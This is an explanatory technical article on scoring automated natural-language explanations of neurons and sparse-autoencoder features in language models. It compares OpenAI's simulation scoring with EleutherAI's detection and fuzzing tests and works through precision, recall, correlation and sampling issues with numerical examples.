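# Simulation and contrastive scoring of automated explanations of neurons and features

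## What is being scored, and what would a good score show?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in words, what makes the internal parts of another active. A language model is a neural network that predicts text using very large arrays of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Researchers used to read through examples by hand to find out what those numbers track. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an earlier model, GPT-2, because manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Such an explanation is therefore of little use without a score that shows how far it can be trusted, and scoring methods differ a good deal in what they reward.

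### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The subject model is the model whose neurons are being studied. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to an activation. A good explanation identifies which inputs make the activation high and which do not.

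Many neurons have no good short description because they are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The image model Inception v1 has a neuron that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars.

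The leading hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity is superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. As long as each concept is rare, few are present at once and the overlaps do little harm, but every neuron takes part in many combinations. Bricken and colleagues also give a toy case in which polysemanticity arises without superposition. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise divides its probability equally among the other three tokens, so its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on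 for both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces the loss, it favors the neuron that responds to two contexts.

The usual remedy is to explain units built out of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to take in the subject model's activations at a token and reproduce them. Write x for the list of activations. Hidden unit i computes

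fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ, b and cᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The network then rebuilds its input as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, one for each hidden unit:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A feature is one of the SAE's hidden units, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x), which makes nearly all of them zero at any one token. There are usually far more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. Their variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations at each token.

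Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, though training does not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. Whether a given feature has a meaning that fits in a sentence is one of the empirical questions people hope a score will answer.

### From passages to a score

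Most work in this area follows the same three steps, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. Then, for each feature, they gave 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each to an explainer, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70b, and asked it to describe the pattern. They marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths. One feature was active in passages about returning or retreating, and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or a reversal.

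In the last step, a scorer reads the explanation and other passages, and predicts where in those passages the feature is active. The scorer is also a language model, and can be the one that wrote the explanation. It has no access to the subject model's internals. The score measures how closely its predictions match the recorded activations.

The passages in the last step need to be new to the explainer. Otherwise, it can earn a good score by describing their incidental details, so Oikarinen and colleagues ask for test data disjoint from the data used to write the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that delphi, the public code library that Paulo and colleagues released for their pipeline, drew both sets of passages with the same random seed. For every feature that Chen checked, the explainer had already been given 10 of the 50 test examples.

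### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, illustrates the two ways an explanation can fail with an SAE feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The example began with a neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-2 explanations, credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad.

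Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a body of text: 15 times after "don't", 10 times after "won't", and 75 times elsewhere, in phrases such as "bus stop" and "stop sign". The feature is active on 25 of these tokens. Recall is the share of those 25 that an explanation covers. Precision is the share of the tokens the explanation covers on which the feature is active.

| Explanation | Tokens covered | Recall | Precision |
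|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/100 = 0.25 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 25 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/25 = 1.00 |

The first explanation is too broad and the second too narrow, yet recall alone gives the first a perfect score and precision alone gives the second one. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adopts a strict reading of an explanation, in which the neuron is active on all and only the text that fits the description. "All" requires precision and "only" requires recall. One way to combine them is to divide the number of tokens that are both covered and active by the number that are either, which gives 0.25, 0.60 and 1.00 for the three rows. Oikarinen and colleagues show why both measures are needed with an imaginary neuron for pets. Recall cannot distinguish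 the right answer, "pet", from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from "dog".

Real explanations go wrong in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects explanations of SAE features, described one feature as being about web development instructions. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts generated to fit that description did not activate the feature. It turned out to track code in the programming language Dart, and texts generated from this narrower explanation activated it strongly.

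Bricken and colleagues judge the feature as a detector of some kind of text, whereas later authors judge the explanation as a predictor of the feature. Their "specificity" (when the feature is active, the text is usually of the right kind) is therefore the explanation's recall, and their "sensitivity" (when the text is of the right kind, the feature is usually active) is its precision. Their best-known case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the explanation "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81. That share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among the strongest, so the measured recall depends heavily on which activations are tested. The precision is also imperfect, because the feature is inactive on some Arabic tokens, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where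 a different feature is active.

Precision is harder to measure than recall. Recall needs only passages where the feature is active, which the first step of the pipeline has already collected. To show that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad, the test has to include bus stops and stop signs, and a few random passages may well contain neither.

### Predicting strengths and telling texts apart

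One way to score an explanation is simulation, OpenAI's method, in which a scorer uses the explanation to predict how strongly each token activates the neuron or feature. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. For example, given a correct explanation of a "stop" feature and the text "Please don't stop now", the scorer should predict a high value at "stop" and zero at the other words.

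In contrastive scoring, the scorer chooses between alternatives and does not estimate how strongly the feature activates. In EleutherAI's tests, it decides which of several passages activate the feature, or whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. In one of Anthropic's tests, it decides which of two features a passage belongs to.

Paulo and colleagues defend the simpler task of predicting whether a feature is active on the grounds that SAE features are sparse. A feature is zero on almost every token, so a predictor that knows only when it is active, and guesses its average non-zero value each time, would capture most of the variation. They add that activating text makes up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a feature, so it is odd to test an explanation mainly on that text. The argument is persuasive for sparse features but weaker for a neuron that takes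 graded values across much of the text. For either kind of unit, a yes-or-no test gives an explanation no credit for correctly identifying where the activation is strongest.

The terminology is not settled. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses "contrastive eval" for a single test, in which a model identifies which of two nearly identical prompts activates a feature. EleutherAI uses the term "classification" and treats the explanation as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating text. Here, "contrastive scoring" refers to the whole family of methods, because in each one the scorer works from a contrast between texts, tokens or features.

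### Whose score is it?

Paulo and colleagues list several uses for a score. Users can use it to judge how faithful one explanation is, it can serve as feedback for improving the explainer, and a low average over many features can reveal a poor SAE. The same number is thus used to assess three different things: the explanation, the interpretability of the feature, and the skill of the models that write and apply explanations.

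A low score for the "stop" feature could have several causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The explainer may have written "the word stop" when a better description was available. The feature may also be active on a scatter of other words, so that no sentence would have scored well. Or the explanation may have been right, and the scorer overlooked "won't".

A low score can come from the explainer, the neuron or feature itself, or the scorer, and all three happen in practice. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, and that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so the explainer caused some of the low scores in its data. It also warned that a neuron may represent many concepts, or a concept for which people have no word, and no explainer can fix that. Paulo and colleagues report higher average simulation scores with Claude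 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with Llama 70b. Anthropic describes a "flower" feature that is active on a description of one kind of flower and inactive on a description of another, and concludes that either the feature fails to capture a clean concept or the interpretation of it is not precise enough. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) regard the difficulty of separating these causes as reason enough to measure features without writing explanations.

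A sensible experiment changes one thing at a time. To measure what the explanation contributes, an experimenter can replace only the explanation with one from another feature. When Chen did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the simulator, its average correlation fell from 0.194 with the right explanations to 0.019 with shuffled ones. The simulator was evidently using the explanations, though 0.194 is a low score. Comparing two explainers requires the same features and scorer. Comparing two SAEs requires the same explainer and scorer, and even then the result only shows how well that explainer explains each SAE's features.

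A high score is less ambiguous than a low one, because it is hard to get unless the feature has a describable pattern, the explainer found it and the scorer could apply it. But a high score can mislead if the test leaves out cases that could expose the explanation's errors. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" scored high under OpenAI's method, although the unit it described was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

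## How does simulation scoring work?

OpenAI published simulation scoring in May 2023, in its paper on explaining GPT-2's neurons. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote a short description of each neuron, and the simulator, which read that description in a fresh prompt and predicted the neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders with the original method of simulating and scoring.

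### Writing the explanation

The explainer uses text on which the neuron is active. According to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) class notes on the paper, OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and generated each neuron's explanation from the 20 that activated it most strongly, which worked better than using random texts.

GPT-4 received each text as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation. OpenAI first rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the neuron's highest activation. If the highest activation was 4.0, for instance, an activation of 2.0 became 5. The simulator later predicted activations on the same scale.

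### From token probabilities to a predicted activation

The simulator's prompt begins with instructions explaining that a neuron responds to some particular thing in a short document, and that activations range from 0 to 10 and are mostly 0. Several worked examples follow, each with an explanation of another neuron and some text with the activations filled in. The prompt ends with the explanation being tested and a new passage with no activations.

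A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and OpenAI's method uses these probabilities directly. At the place where an activation belongs, it looks up the probabilities P(0), P(1), ..., P(10) of the tokens "0" to "10". The predicted activation is their weighted average, or expected value:

p = Σ v·P(v) / Σ P(v), with both sums running over v = 0, 1, ..., 10

Suppose the simulator gives a probability of 0.4 to "10", 0.3 to "8", 0.1 to "0", and the remaining 0.2 to tokens that aren't numbers. Dividing the first three probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so the predicted activation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.375 × 8 + 0.125 × 0 = 8. The average preserves the simulator's uncertainty. If the simulator gives equal probabilities to 0 and 10, the prediction is 5, whereas a single written answer would have to be either 0 or 10.

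OpenAI's code has two ways of collecting these probabilities. One, token-by-token simulation, uses a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the passage up to and including that token, and the model predicts one number. A 50-token passage therefore needs 50 prompts, each repeating the instructions and worked examples.

All-at-once simulation needs only one prompt for the whole passage. Each token appears on its own line, followed by the word "unknown" where its activation would be. OpenAI's interface could return the most probable tokens at each position in a prompt, with their probabilities, regardless of which token was actually there. At each "unknown", the method reads the probabilities of the eleven numbers and discards the rest, without the simulator generating any text. This works only if a number is a plausible continuation for the simulator after a run of "unknown" lines,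 so the worked examples also contain such runs, with real activations starting partway through.

In both versions, the simulator has the text only up to the token whose activation it is predicting, just as GPT-2 does when it computes that activation. Earlier predictions don't influence later ones, because the earlier lines contain "unknown" instead of the simulator's answers.

Both versions depend on access to token probabilities. OpenAI's public interface for chat models stopped returning them for a time, and its researchers added a third version to the code, in which the model writes out each token with a whole number beside it. In this version, the simulator can read the entire passage before it answers, and each answer can depend on the ones before it. If the returned list has the wrong length, the code sets every prediction for that passage to zero, so a formatting mistake lowers the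 score just as a bad explanation would. The all-at-once version also substitutes zero when a line break merges with the token after it, because the code cannot find the prediction for that token.

### Correlating predictions with the truth

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations tᵢ and the predicted ones pᵢ:

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here t̄ and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the predictions tend to be high where the true activations are low.

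In the text "Come next Friday at noon", an imaginary neuron that is strongly active on days of the week and weakly active on times of day would activate strongly on "Friday" and weakly on "noon".

| | Come | next | Friday | at | noon | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "phrases such as 'next Friday'" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
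| Predicted from "times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

For the first explanation, the true and predicted activations both average 2. The true activations differ from their average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the predictions differ from theirs by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 60. The squared differences sum to 48 and 80, so r = 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97. For the second explanation, the same steps give 40/√(48 × 120) = 0.53.

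The first explanation misses "noon" and loses almost nothing, while the third identifies "noon" but misses "Friday" and scores zero. The formula multiplies and squares differences from the average, so the strongest activations dominate the score, and an explanation of a neuron's weaker activity earns little credit. The second explanation is too broad, and its score falls only because the passage happens to contain "next", a word it wrongly covers. Without that word, the score would not have revealed the error, which is why EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall.

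Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, because the factor of two cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves it unchanged. The score therefore does not depend on whether the simulator gets the absolute size of the activations right, which is convenient because the simulator's predictions are on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10 and it has no information about the neuron's real units.

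Other measures, such as R², do depend on absolute size. R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². The first explanation in the table has an R² of 0.83, but doubling its predictions would lower R² to about −2.1. For such measures, OpenAI's code allows for a calibration step that converts simulated values into the neuron's units. If the conversion halves each value, a prediction of 1.1 becomes 0.55. Calibration also matters for ablation scoring, in which researchers replace the real activations in the subject model with simulated ones. It doesn't change a correlation if it only multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant.

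When there are several test passages, the code pools all their tokens into one list and computes a single correlation, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each passage. If the neuron is inactive throughout a passage, that passage has no correlation of its own, because Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² is zero and the formula divides by zero. When pooled with the others, the passage still lowers the score of an explanation that predicts activity there.

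Pearson correlation has held up well as a metric. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity tests on 18 metrics, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, which check whether a metric's score changes when an explanation covers too little or too much. Only five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The weaknesses of simulation scoring lie mostly in the test passages and simulator predictions used to calculate the score.

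### Which passages to score on

There are two standard ways to choose the test passages. Random-only sampling draws them at random from a body of text. Top-and-random sampling mixes random passages with those that activate the neuron most strongly.

Random-only sampling is closer to how the neuron behaves in ordinary use, but the sample may contain few or no activations. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, and the test set is 20 random passages of 50 tokens each. If the activations are scattered independently, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 tokens is active. Otherwise, the true activations are all zero and the score is undefined.

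Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for top-and-random sampling. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activity, but its strongest activations may still follow a single pattern. Scoring on the passages that produce them indicates how well the method would work if researchers had already solved polysemanticity. But a high top-and-random score is little evidence of how well the explanation fits the neuron's weaker activations, and the random passages are only a weak check on explanations that are too broad.

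OpenAI's released data can be used to test the explanations on other selections of passages. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the files for each GPT-2 XL neuron include the top-activating passages, random samples from several ranges of activation strength, and a completely random sample.

### What OpenAI found

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI interprets a score this high as a sign that the explanation captures, by GPT-4's estimate, most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most strongly. It adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151. Squaring a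 correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for 0.151.

Scores were lower in later layers than in earlier ones and fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, which would also lower the average for larger models. GPT-4 may have failed to find or apply subtler patterns, so the fall does not establish that neurons in larger models are harder to describe.

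To find out whether GPT-4's explanations captured anything beyond individual words, the researchers compared them with a lookup table that predicts the neuron's average activation for each token, ignoring context. An explanation that scores no higher than the table has not been shown to capture any effect of context. Co-author Dan Mossing used such comparisons to find neurons with less obvious behavior, including some that respond to similes.

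Apart from a more capable explainer, two changes raised the scores. In the first, GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its explanation, was given the neuron's real activations on them, and revised the explanation. The second was to train the subject model with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation), which made its neurons easier to explain.

An explainer and a simulator built from the same model could in principle share associations that people do not, so an explanation that looks wrong or meaningless to a reader might still produce accurate predictions and score well. OpenAI tested for this by asking people to compare explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the ones with higher scores. This is good evidence that high scores don't come from such shared associations, but weaker evidence that the preferred explanations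 are accurate, because a broad explanation can both look right to a person and score well with a simulator if neither sees the cases where it fails.

In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly run the GPT-2 models with an optimized version of their activation function instead of the original, so the recorded activations were slightly off. For GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009 and the 99th percentile was 0.084. The effect on the scores is probably small, since the explanations and the tests both used the same activations.

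### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

If neurons score badly because they mix several concepts, some weighted combination of neurons might score better. Bills and colleagues searched for such combinations, which they call directions. A direction is a list of weights w, one for each neuron in a layer. Its activation at a token is w · x, where x is the list of those neurons' activations at that token. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

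The search starts from random weights and repeats two steps:

1. Treat the direction as if it were a neuron: collect its activations on text, have the explainer describe them, and have the simulator predict activations from the description.
2. Hold those predictions fixed, and adjust the weights to increase the correlation between w · x and the predictions.

It would be very hard to calculate how a small change in the weights affects the explainer's wording. Keeping the predictions fixed avoids this calculation. The correlation is then a smooth function of the weights, and its slope shows which way to move each one. The second step is closely related to linear regression, which also looks for the weighted sum of inputs that best matches a target.

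In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is better than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. So GPT-2 XL has directions with simple descriptions, even in a layer whose neurons mostly lack them. But the search adjusted thousands of weights to raise the score, while the neurons were not optimized for it, and a direction can match a description well without the model using it for anything. SAE training does not use explanations, so it does not optimize features for high simulation scores.

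### The simulator as part of the instrument

A correct explanation gets a low score if the simulator applies it badly, and for rare features even occasional false alarms lower the score sharply. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, and the simulator identifies every active token correctly. If it also predicts activity on 0.1% of the inactive tokens, it produces about as many false alarms as correct predictions, and r drops to 0.71. With false alarms on 1% of the inactive tokens, r is 0.30, which most readers would take as a failure even though the explanation is perfect and the simulator is right on 99% of tokens.

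OpenAI found that larger models were better simulators, though none matched people in its human evaluation. Some low scores from GPT-4, the best simulator available in 2023, must therefore reflect its own mistakes, but the scores do not show how many. Later models may well simulate better, which is a reason not to compare scores from different simulators.

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, directly measured how much the simulator matters. They scored the same explanations of 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two simulators. One was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, prompted in OpenAI's way. The other was a model they had trained for the task, with about a ninth as many parameters.

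| Explanations | Prompted 70B simulator | Fine-tuned 8B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Written by a human expert | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Changing the simulator raised the average score by more than 0.2 for both sets of explanations. The automated explanations scored higher than the human ones with both simulators, but only by 0.04 to 0.06. The comparison between the two sets is therefore more trustworthy than any of the four averages.

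### Training a simulator

Transluce wanted to score many candidate explanations for each of the 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but prompted simulation was too slow. A prompted simulator has to be a large model, and its prompt is long because every token is surrounded by separators and placeholders. The method also needs token probabilities, so most proprietary models couldn't be used.

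Choi and colleagues solved this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that is, training it further on this one task. The resulting simulator reads an explanation and a passage, and outputs a level from 0 to 10 at every token of the passage instead of predicting the next token. It needs no worked examples or placeholders. Ideally, the training data would pair real activations with accurate explanations, but these take a lot of work to write by hand, so they trained in two stages. The first simulator learned from about 2,100 neurons, with explanations picked at random from the candidates that an explainer had written. They then used this simulator to choose the best candidate for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the second simulator on those.

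One neuron is active on word fragments such as "ab", in text ranging from English legal notices in capitals to Russian and Italian. Among five candidate explanations of this neuron, a list of fragments including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. An explanation about capitalized letters, especially "A" and "B", scored 0.28, and three vaguer ones, such as terms related to technical information or official documentation, scored 0.08 or less. The score is easier to use for ranking candidates than for judging one explanation in isolation, because the neuron, the passages and the simulator are the same for all five.

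The test set for each neuron was the 20 passages with the strongest activations plus five random ones. Many layers had a typical score near or above 0.5, whereas the scores in OpenAI's layers had clustered near zero. The improvement reflects more than better explanations, because Choi and colleagues used a different subject model, different text and a trained simulator, and kept the best of 25 candidate explanations for each neuron.

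The automated explanation scored higher than the human expert's for 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and for 65 with the prompted one, but the conditions differed. The human, one of the authors, could use the simulator's score to revise each explanation but tried only about three per neuron, while the automated method tried 25. To limit the advantage of having more attempts, the researchers chose the best explanation on one set of passages and reported its score on another. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, but it used a different explainer, didn't train a simulator and didn't select among 25 candidates.

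Fine-tuning can make a simulator score explanations too high, the opposite of the error expected from a weak simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator may learn uninterpretable patterns linking explanations to activations, and so give high scores to explanations that are less useful to people. This is plausible because the first stage of training used randomly selected explanations, many of them presumably poor, and still trained the simulator to predict the true activations. The simulator could do better by learning how neurons tend to activate when this explainer uses a certain vague phrase than by taking the phrase literally, and it would then score vague explanations higher than they deserve. The prompted 70B model had no such training, so its agreement on which set of explanations was better is valuable. The researchers propose training future simulators on the activations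 people would predict from an explanation, which would tie the score to human understanding.

Transluce then fine-tuned explainers on the highest-scoring explanations. When training examples are chosen by simulation score, the explainer can pick up any quirk of the simulator, and the two may agree with each other more than either agrees with a careful reader. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also fine-tunes models to describe features, among other tasks, and finds evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining its own internals.

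### Simulators for image models

Simulation scoring also works for image models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, as the simulator. It makes a prediction for each whole image instead of each token. Existing explanations of image neurons scored poorly. The paper's method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, did more than three times as well on a version of ablation scoring.

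People can also take the simulator's place. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) has crowd workers predict the activations of neurons in image models, and correlates their predictions with the true activations. Showing the workers random images would waste most of their effort, so the researchers select the most informative images and correct for the selection afterwards, which cuts labeling by a factor of about 30. They also combine several workers' answers using a statistical model that allows for mistakes. The weighted-sum explanations again scored best overall, so for image neurons this result does not depend on using SigLIP as the simulator.

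## How do EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores work?

Contrastive tests can be much simpler for the scorer than simulation, requiring only one yes-or-no answer for each passage. EleutherAI introduced two such tests, detection and fuzzing, in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues revised them for their 2025 paper. Both tests are part of delphi, which the forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls the current standard for labelling SAE features.

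### The explanation as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues' case for treating an explanation as a binary classifier depends on most of a sparse feature's variance lying in whether it is active at all. A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction q of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A perfect classifier that predicts μ wherever the feature is active, and zero elsewhere, accounts for this share of the variance:

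share = (1 − q)μ² / [(1 − q)μ² + σ²]

For a sparse feature, q is close to zero and the share is about 1/(1 + σ²/μ²). If σ is half of μ, the share is 80%, compared with 67% for a neuron with the same spread that is active on half of all tokens. If σ is as large as μ, the share is at most 50%, however sparse the feature is. The argument therefore holds only if the feature is sparse and its non-zero activations are fairly similar in size. Chen derives an equivalent formula, stated as a correlation, for passages in which the feature is active only at the middle token.

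Detection and fuzzing treat activation as binary, so a passage on which the feature is barely active counts as much as one on which it is strongly active. The weakly activating passage would have little effect on a simulation score. EleutherAI found that such passages were harder to score, and suggests that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept the feature represents.

### Detection

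Detection tests whether the scorer can pick out whole passages that activate the feature. The July 2024 version had four steps:

1. Sort the activating passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw five passages from each, for a total of 50.
2. Add 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive.
3. Shuffle the passages and give them to the scorer five at a time, along with the explanation. Nothing in the text indicates where the feature is active.
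4. Have the scorer return a list of five digits, with 1 for each passage it expects to activate the feature and 0 for each of the others.

The number of activating passages in a batch varies, so the scorer can't infer the last answer from the first four. The scorer doesn't have to locate the activation within the passage, which is why Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation.

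The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The answer given is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It is also 1 for a passage about a tackle and a guard, which are different positions, but 0 for one about a defensive end. These answers encourage a loose and inconsistent reading of the explanation. A scorer that imitates them may overlook an error in the more specific part of an explanation.

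EleutherAI describes detection as an easier task that smaller models can do reliably. Paulo and colleagues' results partly support this. When different models scored the same explanations, the median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8b, 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70b and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest model did somewhat worse, but replacing the 70b model with Claude did not raise the score, as it had in simulation.

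### Balanced accuracy

With 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, a scorer that always answers 1 is right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages judged correctly + share of non-activating passages judged correctly)

If the scorer is right on 40 of the 50 activating passages and 18 of the 20 non-activating ones, the score is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. A scorer that always answers 1 gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is also what random guessing gets on average.

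Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Because the groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The score is also less noisy, especially for non-activating passages, where one mistake now moves it by 0.5 percentage points instead of 2.5. For a scorer whose true accuracy is 0.80 on activating passages and 0.90 on non-activating ones, the standard error falls from about 0.044 to 0.025, assuming the passages are independent.

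On an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the model Gemma 2 9b, the median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both tests, so the baseline is about 0.5 rather than 0, and a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than a random explanation would get.

An explanation can have a high balanced accuracy and still be a poor guide to where a rare feature is active, because the scorer's precision can be very low in ordinary text. In the worked example, the scorer accepts 42 passages, of which 40 activate the feature, so its precision on the test is 95%. Suppose the feature is active in one passage in 1,000 in ordinary text. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the feature, and the scorer accepts 80 of them. It also accepts 10% of the other 99,900, or 9,990 passages, so its precision is 80/10,070, or about 0.8%.

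According to delphi's documentation, the library now also reports F1 scores and confusion matrices. A confusion matrix counts each kind of right and wrong answer, so unlike a single accuracy figure, it shows whether an explanation loses points by missing activations or by covering too much. F1 depends on precision, so it also changes with the proportion of activating passages in the test.

### Fuzzing

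A scorer can do well on detection by recognizing the general subject of a passage, without identifying the words that activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can pick out those words. EleutherAI took the name from software testing, where engineers feed a program malformed inputs to expose its faults.

In the July 2024 version, all the test passages activate the feature. EleutherAI drew seven passages from each decile and marked some of the tokens in each passage. In five of the seven, the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. In the other two, they are N randomly chosen tokens on which it is inactive, where N is the average number of marked tokens across all the examples. This gives 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones.

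The scorer again receives five passages at a time. It answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. Given the right explanation of a "stop" feature, it should answer 1 to "Please don't «stop» now" and 0 to "Please don't stop «now»". The subject of the passage doesn't help the scorer, because both versions come from text that activates the feature.

However, this design never tests an explanation on uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature, such as "bus stop". The feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and 15 of its 25 activations come after "don't". If the explanation mentions only "don't", a scorer that makes no mistakes will reject the "won't" cases. It then gets 60% of the correctly marked passages and all of the wrongly marked ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The explanation "the word stop" gets 1.00, the same as the correct explanation.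 Detection gives the same three results if none of the random passages contains "stop".

EleutherAI acknowledges that both tests share simulation's bias toward recall, and proposed using text that activates neighboring features as a harder test.

### The problem with wrongly marked passages

In EleutherAI's first results, detection and fuzzing largely agreed on the activating examples for individual features, but the researchers reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard, which concerned them because the wrongly marked tokens had been chosen at random.

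If a scorer accepts nearly every marked passage, its balanced accuracy stays near 0.5 even when the explanation is right. Differences between explanations then come mainly from the correctly marked passages, so the test measures recall and gives almost no information about precision.

The researchers suggested trying more worked examples and more capable scorers. They also proposed better ways to create wrong examples from activating text. One was to replace an activating token with a synonym that does not activate the feature, to check whether an explanation that names a group of words is precise enough. Another was to have a language model replace the relevant context, to test whether the explanation relies too much on that context.

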